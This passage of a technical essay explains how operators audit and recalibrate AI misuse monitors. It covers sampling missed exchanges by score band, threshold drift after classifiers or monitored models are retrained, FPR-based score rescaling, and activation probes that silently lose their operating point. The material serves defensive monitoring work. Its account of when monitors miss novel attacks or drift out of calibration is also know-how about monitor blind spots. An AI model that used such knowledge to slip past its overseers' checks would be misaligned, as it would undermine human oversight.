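A team of 50 reviewers could find 16 missed exchanges in the upper band in about two days. These exchanges are useful for training, but the old classifier already scored them just below the threshold. A new kind of attack might score near 0, so the operator also has to sample the lower band.

To estimate the total number of misses, the operator multiplies the harmful share found in each band by the number of exchanges in that band, then adds the results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same method to estimate how often a model's answers are right. Poor scores do not bias the estimate as long as reviewers choose exchanges at random within each band and weight the bands by size. Without the weights, an audit that concentrates on suspicious exchanges makes harm look far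 more common than it is. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) describes this bias and corrects for it using each item's known probability of being checked.

The best way to divide the checks between the bands depends on their purpose. Neyman's rule, which gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of checks, makes each band's share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of what reviewers will find there. In this example, it assigns 81% of the checks to the lower band because that band is so large. The operator then needs about 131,000 checks instead of 298,000 for the same precision. A developer who mainly wants training examples is better off concentrating on the upper band.

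Neyman's rule also has a drawback. If a pilot audit finds no errors in a band, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the rule assigns that band no further checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of labels that an AI system gave to job advertisements, avoids this by assuming an error rate of 3/n in any such band, where n is the number of items checked. In the lower band here, 20,000 checks that found no misuse would still be consistent with almost 1,500 misses a day.

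A language model can do the first reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that used to run such studies infrequently because human review was slow and expensive. The platform now measures daily. A classifier helps choose the random samples, and a language model labels them. In the running example, a language model that caught every harmful exchange and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones would leave people about 20 exchanges to read for each harmful one, instead of 18,600. But if the language model misses the same attacks as the monitor, the audit will miss them too.

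User reports are a poor substitute. The same study found them only weakly correlated with how common violations were, partly because some people don't report content they want to see. This problem is worse for a misuse monitor, since the person who receives a harmful answer usually asked for it.

Misses discovered by other means, such as a police inquiry, can still disprove an operator's claim about the share of violations it catches. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that confirmed misses limit how high that share can have been. If an operator claims to catch 95% of violations, confirmed misses should not exceed about 5.3% of correct flags. With 464 correct flags a day, 25 confirmed misses from the same day would refute the claim. Finding fewer would not support it, because most misses are never discovered.

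### The same threshold after retraining

A new classifier's scores may be on a different scale from the old one's. Suppose the new classifier separates harmful from harmless scores better, with the means of the two curves 3.2 standard deviations apart instead of 3. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1.25 and the harmful mean is 4, the old threshold of 3.09 produces far too many false alarms. If both curves instead have a standard deviation of 0.8, the old threshold misses more harm than it did with the old classifier.

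| Classifier | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| New, scores spread out | 3.09 | 0.67% | 77% |
| New, scores closer together | 3.09 | 0.006% | 25% |
| New, spread out, threshold reset | 3.86 | 0.1% | 54% |
| New, closer together, threshold reset | 2.47 | 0.1% | 54% |

In the second row, false alarms rise from 10,000 to 67,000 a day, nearly seven times the budget. As with sharpening, this happens because the threshold stayed the same. The new classifier catches more harm than the old one at any given FPR, but users might conclude from the false alarms that it is worse.

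Developers who use someone else's classifier may not know that it has changed. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored comments for toxicity since 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compared the API's first and fifth versions and found drastic differences. The first did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated different groups more equally. Retraining had fixed a fault but also changed what a given score meant.

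Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore about 100,000 text prompts that it had first scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a public benchmark that was only about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

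Pozzobon and colleagues propose a check for benchmarks that would also suit a misuse monitor. They suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it each time a new model joins the benchmark. If the scores have changed, the old results are no longer comparable. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users stay on an older version, so they had no simpler way to detect such changes. Perspective's scores were also based on the assumption that half of all texts were toxic, so they would have needed a base-rate correction in ordinary use. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rescore a fixed set of texts with Perspective.

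Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, handled the problem more openly in ORES, a service that scored edits for likely vandalism. In *new models coming to ores notes august 19th 2016* (2016), Wikimedia warned that the same edit would get a slightly different probability after retraining, and it attached a version number to every score. As Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* describes, tools could also request the threshold that achieved a given result, such as catching 90% of the target edits. A tool that repeated the request after each update would automatically get a suitable new threshold.

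### Scores that keep the same false-positive rate

The rescaling method that Berlin developed at Cisco puts the adjustment into the score itself. For each new version of a classifier, the developer takes these steps:

1. Score a large sample of harmless items with the new classifier and sort the scores.
2. For each score, estimate the share of harmless traffic that would score at least as high. This is the FPR of a threshold placed there.
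3. Convert that FPR to the fixed scale, on which 1% is always 0.3 and 0.1% is always 0.5.

Between these points, the scale follows the logarithm of the FPR, so an FPR of 0.3% becomes a score of about 0.40. In the running example, a raw score of 3.09 from the old classifier and a raw score of 3.86 from the new one, whose scores are more spread out, both become 0.5. A customer who blocks at 0.5 therefore keeps an FPR of 0.1% without changing the threshold.

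In Berlin's test on credit card payments, the FPR on new payments was within a relative error of 2.3% for every target tested from 10% down to 0.1%. For example, a target of 1% produced an FPR of 1.02%.

Berlin reports two figures from the test that can't both be true of one detector. He writes that 24 of the harmless payments used for fitting shared the highest score, so any threshold that flagged some of them had to flag at least 0.04%. He also reports a threshold that flagged 0.01% of the same payments. The figure of 24 may belong to another detector he tried, whose highest scores were tied, but the results for flag rates below 0.04% need checking.

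The test also used only one version of one detector. Scores should keep their meaning after retraining, since each version gets its own conversion, but Berlin didn't retrain the detector and compare the results. He also didn't test the method on requests to an AI system. Cisco sells security products, and an independent test on real AI traffic would be stronger evidence.

Berlin acknowledges that the method depends on harmless traffic staying roughly the same. If harmless users change what they send, a score of 0.5 no longer corresponds to an FPR of 0.1%, and the developer has to repeat the conversion on a fresh sample. The FPR also doesn't measure misses, so Berlin separately compares the TPR of candidate versions before choosing one for release.

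Cisco also suggests using the scale to compare detectors. A score of 0.5 from a prompt injection detector is as rare among harmless requests as a 0.5 from a leaked data detector, but the two scores aren't equally likely to indicate harm, because one kind of attack may be much more common than the other. A policy that blocks a request when either detector reaches 0.5 can have an FPR anywhere from 0.1% to 0.2%, so Cisco advises measuring such combinations separately.

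### OpenAI's moderation scores

OpenAI tried to make its scores stable in another way, by calibrating them as probabilities. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI promised that scores would better reflect the probability of a violation and be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". In a forum post with almost the same title, it added that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" with later ones.

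Perfect calibration doesn't keep the number of flags constant when a classifier is replaced. Suppose the invented service flags every exchange with at least a 0.5 probability of harm, and both the old classifier and a much better one, whose curves are 4 standard deviations apart, are perfectly calibrated. The old classifier would flag 82 exchanges a day, 24 of them harmless, and the better one would flag about 465, 84 of them harmless. A score of 0.5 means the same probability of harm in both cases, but the better classifier gives more exchanges a score at least that high. Calibration suits an operator who applies the cost rule, but one who has promised customers a fixed rate of false alarms would do better with Berlin's scale.

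There is little public evidence on OpenAI's promise. In a developer forum post titled *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork describes switching from the older model to the new one with custom thresholds. Flags rose from about 10 a day to about 1,000, out of a few thousand items, and raising the thresholds didn't solve the problem. Another user replied that the new model's scores were on a different scale and developers would have to set their thresholds again.

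This is one developer's account, and nobody checked how many of the 1,000 items broke the rules. It also doesn't test the promise, which was about later models, not the switch from the old, uncalibrated one. Another forum user scored one text with both models. Its harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while its graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A developer using one threshold for all categories would therefore have gained some flags and lost others.

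OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes the model from September 2024, so the 2024 promise may not yet have been properly tested. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that policies based on its scores may need recalibration, which is sensible but weaker than that promise. A developer who relies on these scores can score a fixed set of harmless texts every week and reset the thresholds if the share flagged changes.

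### Probes and updates to the monitored model

A probe's scores can change even if nobody retrains it, because it reads the activations of the model it monitors, and updating that model changes them. A separate guard model that reads only text isn't affected by changes in activations, though its scores may still shift if the updated model writes in a different style.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely caused big drops in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples, caused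 them in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, the probes for personal information had big drops most often, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations, but in a different form. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, which runs the same texts through the old and new models and learns to convert the new activations into the old ones, which the original probe can read. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would be nearly useless at a strict FPR.

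AUROC can also stay nearly the same when a threshold no longer gives the intended FPR. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the monitored models with updated versions. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates. The FPR at least doubled in 10 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes counted as out of date under Duan's criteria.

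An FPR would rise that much if every score increased by about 1.3 standard deviations of the harmless scores. The order of the scores would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Shire and Kim found that the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores accounted for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the FPR had moved substantially.

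The repair is simple if the developer has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim ran these prompts through the updated models and set the threshold again, which brought the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of their first phase. Converting the activations, as Duan did, was not enough. With one version of that method, the FPR at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

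*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to later models trained from those base models. According to Shire and Kim, the study found the probes reusable when judged by AUROC, but on some of the later models they flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful when used at their default threshold.

A developer should reset a probe's threshold after every update to the monitored model, then measure the TPR on a stored set of harmful prompts. If the TPR has fallen, the probe needs retraining. Stored prompts can only correct for the change in the model, so if users' requests have changed too, the developer also needs a fresh sample of those requests.
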